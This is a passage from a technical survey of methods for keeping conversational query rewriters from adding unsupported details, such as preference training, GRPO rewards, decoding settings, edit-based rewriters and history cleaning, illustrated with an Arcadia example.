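DPO helped slightly on every dataset, but the difference in GPT-4's preferences was not statistically significant on PaQa. The paper's text mentions win rates more than twice as high in some cases, but the largest ratio in its results is about 1.4. Neither measure counts how many questions contained an invented detail.

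The choice of ungrounded model mattered about as much as DPO. When Kebir and colleagues generated the rejected examples with the original Llama model, which had never learned to write clarifying questions, AlignScore on ClariQ was 50.8, slightly lower than with no preference training. Many of those examples didn't look like clarifying questions, so the model being trained could tell them from the preferred ones without checking the passages.

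The evidence for SCOPE is stronger and includes human judgements. With Llama 2 7B, SCOPE raised AlignScore from 80.7 to 83.7 on summaries of messenger conversations and from 46.9 to 58.2 on medical articles. Five annotators compared 125 pairs of table descriptions and judged SCOPE's more faithful in 40% of cases and the ordinary fine-tuned model's in 15%. They were told to penalise any detail absent from the table, even if it was true. The National Theatre rewrite would be unfaithful by the same standard.

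### What carries over to rewriting

To apply this method to query rewriting, a developer would train one rewriter on whole conversations and another on the current queries alone. The second would have to guess what "it" refers to in "When was it first performed?" and might write *Hamlet*. Mixing the two should therefore produce many wrong referents.

Training against unfaithful rewrites may reduce additions like "the National Theatre". If the reference rewrites contain no such additions, even a rewriter that was never given the conversation history learns to stop after "first performed". To get enough examples of this error, a developer could have a program or a larger model insert a plausible place or date into a faithful rewrite. The two rewrites in each pair would then be otherwise identical.

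Rewrites are also much shorter than summaries. With α at 0.1, about 35% of ten-token rewrites would contain no token from the ungrounded model, so the grounded model's own output, possibly a good rewrite, would become a rejected example. A higher α makes this rare, but the two models will still often produce the same words when copying from the query. Each rejected rewrite therefore needs a check that it is unfaithful. The preferred rewrite also needs a check, because DPO would make the model more likely to produce any unsupported addition that rewrite contains.

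### The GRPO advantage

DPO usually works from pairs prepared before training starts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples new outputs as the model changes, so it can correct errors that appear during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, converts the reward rᵢ of each output in a group into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

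Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an output gets the same advantage. A separate penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

If the model samples 32 rewrites, and four earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each successful rewrite then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. If only one had succeeded, its advantage would be about +5.57. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the outputs are right or nearly all are wrong.

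If all the outputs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a reward of 0 or 1, a probability of success p and G samples, this happens with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

For p = 0.1, that is 43% with eight samples but 3% with 32. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had this problem when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite single questions (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*). With a reward of 0 or 1, rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups of eight. A graded reward that combined search results with a judge's ratings raised this to 44% and improved search scores by up to 6.7%.

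Bansal and colleagues' reward includes what they call a faithfulness gate, which reduces the search part of the reward if the rewrite drops words or names from the question. The gate doesn't check for additions, so it wouldn't penalise a rewrite that keeps the whole question and adds the National Theatre. The judge might catch the addition when it rates whether names are grounded, but it might also reward it for making the query more specific. The gains they report are in search quality, not faithfulness.

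### WeFair's training data

Ren and colleagues started from four weeks of WeChat searches in which a user failed with one query and then succeeded with another. They first removed cases where the second query added no new characters or only function words, shared almost no characters with the first, or added text with no match in the user's history.

The remaining cases went through the two majority votes described earlier, the first on intent and useful information and the second on support in the user's history. The 138,000 cases that passed both became rewriting examples, with the user's own second query as the target.

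The 461,000 preservation examples were either queries that had already led the user to watch a video or cases that passed the first vote but failed the second. Suppose a user searched for "crepe cake" and then "dairy-free crepe cake recipe", but the history doesn't mention dairy. The second query may be just what the user wanted, but a rewriter could not have predicted it. The training target becomes the unchanged original query, provided another model confirms that this query is clear and that the history gives no definite reason to change it.

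WeWrite, the system that WeFair replaced, had already used such examples. Cheng and colleagues raised accuracy after SFT from 50.0% to 53.5% by adding a language model that checked whether the user's history contained the new words. Accuracy here means similarity to the user's next query, not faithfulness.

This way of making preservation examples would need to change for conversations. A user might ask "When was it first performed?" and then "When was *Arcadia* first performed at the National Theatre?" The history doesn't support adding the theatre, but the first question still needs a rewrite to replace "it". The target should be "When was *Arcadia* first performed?" rather than the unchanged first question.

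### From SFT to exact matching

WeFair's SFT has three phases. The model first learns to predict a user's query from the history alone, using up to 1.5 million examples. In the second phase, it learns to write a short explanation followed by the rewrite or the decision to preserve the query. In the third, it learns to give the result directly. A 2-billion-parameter model reached an overall accuracy of 47.2% with only the last phase and 55.5% with all three. Overall accuracy is the share of test queries that the model either rewrote acceptably, according to the judge, or correctly left unchanged.

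In the next stage, DPO, the model generates 64 candidates for each query. The preferred rewrite is either the user's own or a candidate that puts a relevant video the user later watched in the top ten results. The rejected rewrite retrieves no such video in the top 100. Where no rewrite is needed, keeping the query unchanged is preferred to a generated rewrite. RAC's pairs contrast faithful text with unfaithful text, but these pairs don't, so a candidate that invents a detail and finds the right video can be preferred to a faithful one that misses it.

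In the last stage, GRPO samples 32 outputs per query. The reward is 2 for an output that exactly matches the user's rewrite, 0.5 for one that correctly leaves the query unchanged, and 0 otherwise. An output with an invented detail therefore gets 0, unless the user typed the same detail and the screening missed it.

The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model after different combinations of training stages, with the same total amount of training data. The faulty-rewrite rate is the share of queries needing a rewrite that the model rewrote, minus the share for which the judge accepted the rewrite.

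| Training | Acceptable rewrites | Faulty rewrites | Correctly left unchanged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.67% | 21.58% | 25.45% | 55.48% |
| SFT and DPO | 75.86% | 19.79% | 22.78% | 56.54% |
| SFT and GRPO | 78.93% | 14.35% | 55.37% | 70.35% |
| SFT, DPO and GRPO | 83.95% | 10.56% | 53.35% | 72.81% |

Exact-match GRPO made the biggest difference. Overall accuracy rose 17.3 points from SFT to the full system, with about 10 points coming from leaving more queries unchanged and 7 from better rewrites. DPO alone made the model slightly more likely to rewrite queries that needed no change. It was more useful before GRPO, where it raised the share of acceptable rewrites by 5 points.

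Ren and colleagues report hallucination rates only for finished systems, so it is unclear which stage reduced invented content. The rate of faulty rewrites fell by half, from 21.6% to 10.6%, but faulty rewrites also include intent drift and other errors. Hallucinations made up less than a quarter of the finished model's faulty rewrites. The hallucination rate after SFT alone could have been close to the final 2.4% or several times higher.

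### Why partial credit made the model worse

Exact matching gives no credit for a good paraphrase. The judge accepted the full system's rewrites for 84% of the queries that needed one, but only 26% matched the user's wording exactly, so more than two-thirds of the acceptable rewrites would have received no reward in training.

Ren and colleagues tried giving an extra reward of up to 0.5 to outputs that came close. One version measured how many characters the output shared with the user's rewrite, and another checked whether the output retrieved a video the user later watched. In two more versions, a 4-billion-parameter model judged whether the output kept the intended meaning. One of these used a single judgment, and the other sampled four and required all of them to accept the output. All the versions started from the SFT model, without DPO.

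To see why these additions did harm, they measured the purity of the training signal on 500 queries. Positive purity is the share of positive-advantage outputs that the evaluation judge marked right, and negative purity is the share of negative-advantage outputs that it marked wrong.

| Reward | Positive purity | Negative purity | Correctly left unchanged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
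| Exact match only | 100.0% | 71.5% | 55.4% | 70.4% |
| Plus similarity | 83.0% | 61.6% | 13.8% | 46.6% |
| Plus viewing | 70.3% | 65.6% | 15.9% | 46.1% |
| Plus learned judge | 72.3% | 76.3% | 14.2% | 48.6% |
| Plus learned judge, four votes | 64.5% | 76.3% | 17.4% | 50.8% |

Every version with partial credit did worse than the SFT model it started from, which had an overall accuracy of 55.5%.

Suppose the user's own rewrite is "When was *Arcadia* first performed?" and the model samples, in equal numbers, the same question with "at the National Theatre" added and "What year did *Arcadia* premiere?" If similarity were measured by shared words instead of characters, the bonus would be about 0.36 for the unfaithful rewrite and 0.10 for the faithful one, so training would make the model more likely to add the invented theatre. With exact matching alone, both would earn zero and the group would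 have no effect on training.

When a group contains an exact match, the exact-match reward lowers the probability of the outputs that don't match, including good paraphrases. In the test, 28.5% of the outputs it discouraged were acceptable. Ren and colleagues argue that this does little harm because a correct output in the same group always gets a positive advantage.

Purity doesn't explain all the results. Requiring four votes from the learned judge lowered both positive and overall purity but raised accuracy. About 70% of the accuracy gap between that version and exact matching came from queries that needed no rewrite. This is probably because the bonus for an acceptable rewrite was as large as the maximum reward for correctly leaving a query alone, which encouraged the model to rewrite too often. To separate this effect from purity, Ren and colleagues would have had to raise the preservation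 reward in the versions with a bonus.

All-or-nothing rewards have also reduced hallucination in question answering. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, giving an answer a reward of 1 only if a checker found nothing in it that contradicted retrieved documents. For long answers from the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of false claims fell by 43%, compared with 29% when the reward was the share of claims that were correct. The same reward would not suit a rewriter, because a detail can be unsupported without contradicting anything. Even a stricter check for unsupported additions would give the full reward to a rewriter that copied every query unchanged.

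### Earning reward by declining to rewrite

WeFair's exact matching gives no reward for leaving a query unchanged if the user's next search shows that it needed a rewrite. But leaving queries unchanged is still the easier way to earn a reward, because there is only one way to do it and many ways to word a rewrite. Ren and colleagues therefore gave a smaller reward for unchanged queries.

Let s be the probability that a query should stay unchanged, and e the probability that a rewrite matches exactly when one is needed. The expected rewards are

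rewriting: 2 × (1 − s) × e

leaving unchanged: 0.5 × s

In the finished 2-billion-parameter model, e was about 0.28, so the two are equal when s is about 53%. The model therefore does best by choosing whichever decision is more likely to be right. With equal rewards, it would have done best by declining whenever s was above about 22%.

These weights work only because WeFair omits one step of standard GRPO, the division by the standard deviation. If four of 32 outputs are correct, each has an advantage of +1.75 when the target is a rewrite and +0.44 when it is preservation. Division would make the advantage +2.65 in both cases, cancelling the difference between the rewards.

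The finished model still rewrote nearly all the queries that needed rewriting and almost half of those that didn't, so it hadn't simply learned to decline. The balance would probably need adjusting for a different search engine, or as the model's exact-match rate changes during training.

Exact matching would be harder to use for conversations. WeFair's outputs average about eight tokens, while a full question is usually longer and can be worded in more ways. If only one sample in 100 matched, 72% of groups of 32 would contain no match, and the model would learn nothing from them. A developer could instead require an exact match only for names, dates and numbers. This would give the full reward to "When did Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* premiere?" and none to a version that added the National Theatre. But it would miss the same errors as counting added names, and Ren and colleagues did not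 test anything like it.

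## Decoding settings and rewriters limited to words from the conversation

Developers can also change what ends up in a rewrite without retraining the model, by adjusting decoding, the step in which software turns the model's word probabilities into text. The simplest adjustment makes word choice less random. Another compares the model's predictions with and without the conversation history. A stricter approach prevents the rewriter from using any name that isn't in the conversation. Tests of these methods have measured search quality, overlap with reference rewrites, or faithfulness in question answering and summarizing, but none of those described here counted unsupported additions in conversational rewrites.

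### Temperature

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The software divides each logit z by a number called the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(z ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(z ÷ T) over all tokens)

A low temperature widens the gaps between tokens' scores, so the software picks the highest-scoring token more often. At temperature 0, it always picks that token. Suppose only two names are possible, one supported by the conversation and one invented, and their logits differ by 2.

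| Temperature | Chance of the invented name if the supported one leads | Chance of the invented name if the invented one leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| 0.7 | 5.4% | 94.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 99.87% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

When the model gives the supported name the highest probability, a low temperature almost eliminates invented names. The effect is larger for a whole rewrite, because one invented name is enough to make it wrong. With three such choices in a rewrite, the chance of at least one invented name is about 32% at temperature 1 and 0.4% at temperature 0.3.

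If a model gives an invented name the highest probability, because it has misinterpreted "it" or drawn on a fact memorized in training, a low temperature will make it repeat the error almost every time.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested a lower temperature on six chat models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions from passages, some of which contradicted facts the models had memorized. Lowering the temperature from the usual 0.6 or 0.7 to 0.3 raised the average score on the contradictory passages only from 60.3 to 60.5. Most of the wrong answers were therefore probably the ones to which the models assigned the highest probability, rather than results of random sampling.

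The usual settings also left little randomness to remove, because they included top-p sampling, which keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold (0.8 for the Qwen models). In the example above, the supported name has a 94.6% chance at temperature 0.7, so it passes the threshold alone and the software discards the invented name.

### The Caraman system

Caraman and Silaghi (2026) directly tested temperature in a conversational rewriter in *Caraman at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, an entry in the shared task built on MTRAG. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with LoRA on 699 reference rewrites. The prompt gave the model up to ten turns of history and asked for a concise standalone query. At each of seven temperatures, they rewrote 164 held-out queries, searched with both BM25 and a dense retriever, and reranked the results. The table shows search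 quality (nDCG@5).

| Temperature | All 164 queries | Wikipedia (27) | Cloud documentation (47) | Finance forums (28) | Government pages (62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.371 | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.275 | 0.296 |
| 0.0 | 0.416 | 0.550 | 0.473 | 0.321 | 0.358 |
| 0.1 | 0.408 | 0.542 | 0.472 | 0.290 | 0.354 |
| 0.2 | 0.422 | 0.563 | 0.468 | 0.321 | 0.371 |
| 0.3 | 0.416 | 0.544 | 0.441 | 0.346 | 0.373 |
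| 0.5 | 0.403 | 0.524 | 0.463 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| 0.7 | 0.390 | 0.527 | 0.438 | 0.280 | 0.343 |
| 1.0 | 0.380 | 0.522 | 0.440 | 0.233 | 0.338 |

Rewriting improved the score by 0.051 at temperature 0.2 but by only 0.009 at 1.0, so the extra randomness removed about four-fifths of the benefit. On the finance forums, rewriting at 1.0 was worse than not rewriting. Invented details may be part of the reason, but a high temperature can also produce wrong referents, omissions or awkward wording, and the search scores don't measure each kind of error separately.

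Caraman and Silaghi conclude that each subject needs its own temperature, but the evidence for this is thin. They suggest that technical documentation does best at 0 because a random substitution can corrupt an exact term such as "VPC peering", while informal questions benefit from some variation. However, the overall score is lower at 0.1 than at either 0 or 0.2, which suggests that small differences in these scores are mostly noise. Choosing the best temperature for each subject would have raised the average only from 0.422 to about 0.428, even when measured on the same queries used to choose the temperatures.

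On the official test questions, the system scored 0.531 and came eighth of 38. Caraman and Silaghi take the higher score as a sign that the tuned temperatures work on new conversations, but the test questions may have been easier. The safest conclusion from the experiment is that a rewriter should run at a temperature of about 0.3 or below.

Adding a hint about the question's subject to the prompt, such as "This is a technical cloud computing query", lowered nDCG@5 to 0.350, below the score without any rewriting. According to Caraman and Silaghi, the hint made the queries too narrow and added jargon that was absent from the user's question. Any such jargon that was also absent from the conversation history was an unsupported addition. Having the model write three versions of each query and merging their search results also scored 0.350, because the extra versions brought in poor results.

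The system also skips the rewriter on the first turn of a conversation. With no history, there is nothing to resolve, so any detail the rewriter added would come from outside the conversation. On 19 opening questions, skipping it left the search score unchanged at 0.381 and reduced processing time by 29%.

### Context-aware decoding

Lowering the temperature can't help when the wrong name has the highest score, but context-aware decoding sometimes can. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the history and once without it, and combines the logits. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives the formula, which in the terms used here is

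adjusted score = (1 + a) × logit with history − a × logit without history

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment. The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

adjusted score = logit with history + a × (logit with history − logit without history)

Each token therefore gets a bonus in proportion to how much the history raised its score. Suppose the user has been discussing *Arcadia* and asks, "When was it first performed?", but the model leans towards *Hamlet*, a much more famous play. With a = 0.5, the scores are:

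| Title | With history | Without history | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arcadia* | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0 |
| *Hamlet* | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.5 |

The history had no effect on *Hamlet*, so its score stays the same. In this example, *Arcadia* moves into first place for any a above 0.25.

The method is less useful when the model adds a theatre that the conversation didn't mention. By the time the model has written "When was the play *Arcadia* first performed", both runs contain the title. If both give "at" a logit of 2.5 and the question mark 2.0, the adjustment changes nothing, so the model still writes "at" and then names a theatre.

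The method can also damage a complete query. Suppose that after discussing *Hamlet*, the user types, "When was *Arcadia* first performed?" The model can copy the title from the query, so *Arcadia* scores 3.0 with or without the history. *Hamlet* scores 2.0 with the history and −1.0 without it. With a = 0.5, the adjusted scores are 3.0 for *Arcadia* and 3.5 for *Hamlet*, so the rewriter wrongly replaces *Arcadia* with *Hamlet*.

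### Tests of context-aware decoding on small models

Lee and colleagues found both the benefit and the damage in question answering, using a strength of 1. The table shows average scores for their five models of up to 8 billion parameters, on passages that contradicted a memorized fact and on ordinary passages. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer or, in one test, multiple-choice accuracy.

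| Model | Contradictory passages, normal decoding | Contradictory passages, context-aware | Ordinary passages, normal decoding | Ordinary passages, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.7 | 63.3 | 69.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.9 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.6 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6 | 73.9 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 71.0 | 79.7 | 73.6 |

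The method helped most where a model had been ignoring the passage. On questions where the correct name in the passage had been replaced with another, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 46.4 to 58.9, but Qwen3 1.7B's only from 62.6 to 63.0.

With context-aware decoding, every model except Mistral got worse on ordinary passages. Mistral tended to answer in full sentences, and the method shortened its answers, which raises an overlap score. In one failure, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly answered that Rashida Jones played a character in a film, but with context-aware decoding it gave the character's name instead. The model already knew the actor, so the passage had barely raised the score of her name. The complete *Arcadia* query goes wrong for the same reason.

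Lee and colleagues' own method reduces the damage by making two comparisons instead of one. One uses the same prompt with a passage from a different question. The other keeps the passage but reverses the instruction, telling the model to ignore it and answer from its own knowledge:

adjusted score = s + 1.0 × (s − s with reversed instruction) + 0.5 × (s − s with other passage)

Here s is the log of the token's probability under the full prompt. Across all six models, this method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, while standard context-aware decoding gained 7.8 on contradictory passages and lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. On Qwen3 1.7B, however, this method gained less than two points on contradictory passages and lost about one on ordinary ones.

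A reversed instruction might suit rewriting better than a missing history, because it could target additions directly. The normal prompt would tell the rewriter to add nothing, and the comparison prompt would tell it to add helpful details. Suppose that after "first performed", the normal prompt gives scores of 2.5 for "at" and 2.0 for the question mark, while the comparison prompt gives 3.5 for "at" and 1.0 for the question mark. With a strength of 0.5, the adjusted scores are 2.0 for "at" and 2.5 for the question mark, so the rewrite correctly ends there. This idea is extrapolated from question answering, and none of these studies tested it on a rewriter.

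The main practical drawback is slower generation. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice for every token, and Lee and colleagues measured 3.1 times the normal generation time for their three-run method. A twenty-token rewrite that normally takes 0.2 seconds would take roughly 0.4 seconds with the first method and 0.6 with the second. Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) propose a faster alternative in *SFAD*. They use DPO to train a draft model to stay faithful to the context, then have another model check the tokens it proposes (speculative decoding). They report a 2.48-fold speedup, but their method requires extra training, which context-aware decoding does not.

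### Rewriters that edit instead of writing

Some rewriters can't invent a name because they never write one. They keep or delete each word of the user's query and copy in phrases from the conversation. Hao, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Dialogue Utterance Rewriting as Sequence Tagging*, built an early version on BERT, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. For each word of the query, their system makes two decisions:

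- whether to delete the word
- which continuous phrase from the history, if any, to insert before it

For "When was it first performed?", the system would delete "it", insert "the play *Arcadia*" from the user's earlier question, and leave the other words unchanged.

To create training examples, Hao and colleagues worked out which edits would turn each query into its reference rewrite. If the reference contained words they couldn't find in the history, they dropped the example. This removed 6.0% of one Chinese dataset and 6.5% of another. The step would also filter out reference rewrites with unsupported additions, such as "at the National Theatre", but it discards faithful rewrites that use new words or a different word order too.

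Suppose the user in the *Arcadia* conversation also mentioned *Hamlet* earlier on. The table shows what an edit-based rewriter could produce.

| Rewrite | Faithful? | Possible with edits alone? |
|---|---|---|
| When was the play *Arcadia* first performed? | Yes | Yes |
| When was *Arcadia* first performed at the National Theatre? | No | No |
| When was *Hamlet* first performed? | No | Yes |
| When did *Arcadia* premiere? | Yes | No |

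The tagger, which has far fewer possible outputs, also performed better on unfamiliar conversations. Hao and colleagues trained several rewriters on one of the Chinese datasets and tested them on the other. A generator that could copy words or write its own matched the reference exactly in 51.3% of cases on the familiar dataset but only 7.4% on the unfamiliar one. The best version of the tagger fell from 63.0% to 31.8%. When they swapped the two datasets, the tagger's lead over the best earlier system was much smaller, at 29.4% against 27.2%.

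These figures measure overlap with reference rewrites. Three people also compared 500 pairs of outputs on the unfamiliar dataset. They preferred the tagger's output in 23.0% of cases and the generator's in 13.8%, and the rest were ties. In many of the cases where the tagger lost, the cause was awkward word order.

These systems often lack fluency because they choose each edit without evaluating the finished sentence. If a user who has been discussing yoga asks, "What are some of the main types?", inserting "yoga" before "types" works, but inserting it one place later gives "the main types yoga?" Hao and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding outputs to which GPT-2 assigned a high probability. On the unfamiliar dataset, this raised exact matches from 24.5% to 31.8%.

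### Google's claim about hallucination

Google used edit-based models in its voice assistant. *Contextual Rephrasing in Google Assistant* (Boffy and Pieraccini, 2022) describes a system that generates several candidate rewrites and picks the one that another model scores highest. Two of its generators, LaserTagger and FELIX, produce edits, and the article calls them "not vulnerable to hallucination".

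That is true only if the edits can't introduce outside content. LaserTagger inserts phrases from a fixed list that its developers extract from the training data, whereas Hao and colleagues' system copies phrases from the conversation. The claim is reasonable if the list contains only words such as "of" and "the", but if the list contained names, LaserTagger could insert one that nobody had mentioned.

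The claim also doesn't cover the system's other generators. One combines words from the conversation into queries that resemble popular searches, and others use large models that write freely. Boffy and Pieraccini give no error rates for any of them.

One of their examples also shows why limiting a rewriter to copied words is too strict. After "Who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*?", the follow-up "When?" becomes "When did William Shakespeare write *Romeo and Juliet*?" The rewrite is faithful, but it uses "did" and "write", which do not appear in the conversation.

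### Newer edit-based models

Later systems score every pairing of a history word with a query word to decide whether the history word should replace the query word, go in front of it, or do neither. *Mining Clues from Incomplete Utterance* (Si, Zeng and Chang, 2023) also marks pronouns and places where a subject or object seems to be missing, to show the model where an edit is likely. Without these marks, exact matches on the smaller Chinese dataset fell from 70.1% to 67.4%.

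Liu, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *RSMLP*, built a version small enough to run in a car. It takes up 368 megabytes and processes a sentence in 70 milliseconds. They report 96% recall accuracy on multi-turn questions in an assistant that answers drivers' questions about their vehicle. This figure measures search quality, and they give no figure for the assistant without the rewriter.

In *Dialogue-RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared their edit-based model with chat models. The edit-based model rewrote about 450 sentences per second on one graphics card, while Qwen2-7B rewrote 2.7 per second on two. On CANARD, the edit-based model scored 51.3 on BLEU-4, compared with 14.7 for ChatGLM3-6B and 22.2 for GPT-4o-mini, which both had three examples in their prompts.

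The difference in BLEU-4 probably exaggerates the difference in quality. In a separate test on their own dataset, Li and colleagues used the rewrites to retrieve documents and had a chat model answer from them. The answers' overlap with the expected ones (ROUGE-L) was 24.6 with the edit-based rewriter and 24.4 with GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini's rewrites had been as poor as its BLEU score suggests, its ROUGE-L score should have been lower. The edit-based rewriter roughly doubled how often the system found the right document, from 37.8% without rewriting to 77.5%.

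Rewriters limited to words from the conversation can still copy the wrong ones. On the larger Chinese dataset, Liu and colleagues' model had a restoration precision of 76.4%, so nearly a quarter of the words it copied from the conversation were absent from the reference. Some may have been acceptable alternatives, but others must have been wrong referents or unnecessary context.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't supply words from outside the conversation, and suggest running a grammar corrector afterwards. Cao and colleagues instead drop this restriction. Their first model proposes edits, and a second reads the proposals together with the conversation and writes the final query freely. In one example, the first model proposed replacing only "this" in "this musical instrument" with "the piano", and the second correctly replaced the whole phrase.

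The second model can also turn a correct proposal into a wrong rewrite. On the smaller Chinese dataset, it did this to 3.4% of the correct proposals and produced the right rewrite from 12.5% of the incorrect ones. On the larger dataset, the figures were 29.7% and 4.8%, partly because the proposals don't specify where to insert new words.

Strictly edit-based systems score only slightly lower on the usual measures. On the smaller dataset, Cao and colleagues' system matched the reference in 73.5% of cases, compared with 70.1% for Si and colleagues, 69.4% for Li and colleagues and 67.9% for Liu and colleagues. Unlike the other three, Cao and colleagues' system does not guarantee that every added word comes from the conversation.

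### Limiting a chat model in the same way

The mildest way to limit a chat model to words from the conversation is to ask for this in the prompt, as Zerhoudi and colleagues did with their minimal rewriter, but the model may not comply. The minimal rewriter scored an nDCG@10 of 0.231, compared with 0.153 for a 3-billion-parameter rewriter that the team had trained on search rewards and 0.345 for queries resolved by hand.

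The decoding software can enforce the limit by setting the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity before choosing each token, which gives the forbidden tokens zero probability. It would allow words from the history and the current query, plus a list of common words such as "did", "of" and "the". It would also need to allow other forms of words in the conversation, so that "wrote" could become "write".

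Models write in word pieces, so the software has to track whole words. If "*Arcadia*" is split into "Arc" and "adia", allowing each piece separately would let the model write "Archive" whenever "hive" was also allowed. The software should therefore permit only "adia" after "Arc". It should treat full names the same way, or the model could combine one playwright's first name with another's surname.

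A constraint on single words can still let the model start a phrase that it has no sensible way to finish. Suppose that after "first performed", the model gives "at the" a probability of 0.6 and the question mark 0.4. Both are allowed, so the software picks "at the" because it is more probable. Almost every likely next word is then the name of a theatre, which the software forbids, and the result may be "first performed at the play?"

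Beam search can avoid this because it keeps several partial rewrites and compares their total probabilities. If all the allowed words after "at the" have a combined probability of 0.02, any rewrite that continues that way has a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. Beam search therefore chooses the rewrite that ends with the question mark, which has a probability of 0.4. The comparison must use the model's original probabilities, because rescaling the allowed words' probabilities to sum to 1 would hide how unlikely the continuation was.

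The constraint causes a different error when the conversation doesn't identify the referent. Suppose the user has mentioned *Hamlet* and then asks about an unnamed play set in an English country house. The model gives *Arcadia* a probability of 0.7, *Hamlet* 0.2 and "the play" 0.1. Forbidding *Arcadia* raises *Hamlet* to 0.67, which blocks an invented title but makes a wrong referent the most likely result. A constrained rewriter therefore needs a way to leave the query unchanged when the most likely name is forbidden.

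A softer version adds a bonus to the scores of words from the conversation without forbidding other words. If an invented name scores 1 point higher than the supported name, a bonus of 2 raises the chance of choosing the supported name over the invented one from 27% to 73% at temperature 1. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on summarizing and question answering with three chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Its simplest version gives every word in the source the same bonus and doesn't need a second run of the model.

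With Llama 3 8B, that version scored 66.3 on an automatic measure of factual consistency for very short news summaries, against 45.8 for context-aware decoding. It also answered more questions correctly when the passage agreed with facts the model had memorized (73.1% against 66.8%), but far fewer when the passage contradicted them (34.9% against 58.5%). A fixed bonus may be too small to override a strongly memorized fact, and a very large one made the summaries worse.

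A more elaborate version gives larger bonuses to words that seem relevant at that point in the text. Three annotators rated its outputs 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, against 3.82 for context-aware decoding, and GPT-4o counted 0.67 hallucinations per output against 1.24. Zhang and colleagues did not compare either method with normal decoding there, so it is unclear how many hallucinations each prevented. If the conversation mentioned both *Hamlet* and *Arcadia*, the simple bonus would favour them equally, so a rewriter's choice between them would still depend on how well it had understood the conversation.

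## Prompts, cleaned-up histories and checks around the rewriter

A developer who can't retrain a rewriter can still skip it when a query makes sense on its own, clean up the conversation before the rewriter reads it, add worked examples to the prompt, or check the rewrite before searching. Most tests of these steps measured search quality, and the counts of invented content come from a related task, turning requests for computing resources into specifications.

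### When to rewrite and how much history to supply

An opening question has no history, so it can go straight to the retriever, as in Caraman and Silaghi's system. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Athanasiou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that skipping the rewrite loses little. The system it describes, which won the retrieval part of the shared task built on MTRAG, rewrites each question in five ways and reranks the results. On opening questions, it raised recall in the first five results only from 87.9% to 89.0%, and on finance forums and technical documentation it did slightly worse than searching with the raw question. On later turns, it raised recall from 44.0% to 56.4%.

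Most of the benefit of the history comes from its recent turns. With a single plain rewrite, recall was 49.0% when the rewriter had no history, 50.6% with two earlier user messages, 52.8% with four and 53.1% with the whole conversation. Adding the assistant's replies made almost no difference on average, but a rewriter without them would miss names that appear only there, such as Stoppard's in the *Arcadia* conversation. Cutting early turns can also remove the name that a pronoun refers to. Caraman and Silaghi mention this risk for conversations that exceed their rewriter's 2,048-token limit.

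### Cleaning the history first

*CHIQ* tested whether a small chat model writes better queries after tidying the conversation. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 goes through these steps, each with its own prompt:

1. Decide whether the new question changes the subject. If it does, keep only the last exchange.
2. Restate the new question with its references and acronyms spelled out.
3. Expand the assistant's last reply so that it makes sense alone.
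4. Guess an answer to the new question.
5. If the subject hasn't changed, summarize the resulting conversation.

The model then writes a search query from the result, so one question can take six model calls. The table shows search quality (nDCG@3, out of 100) with a dense retriever.

| Model | History | CAsT 2019 | CAsT 2020 | CAsT 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5 | 27.9 | 37.2 |
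| Llama 2 7B | Cleaned | 47.6 | 34.4 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 42.0 | 30.4 | 41.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Cleaned | 47.2 | 34.4 | 47.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Original | 40.8 | 36.2 | 41.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Cleaned | 46.4 | 40.5 | 42.8 |

Llama 2 gained about five to six points each year. With a cleaned history, it beat ChatGPT with the original history in 2019 and, very slightly, in 2021.

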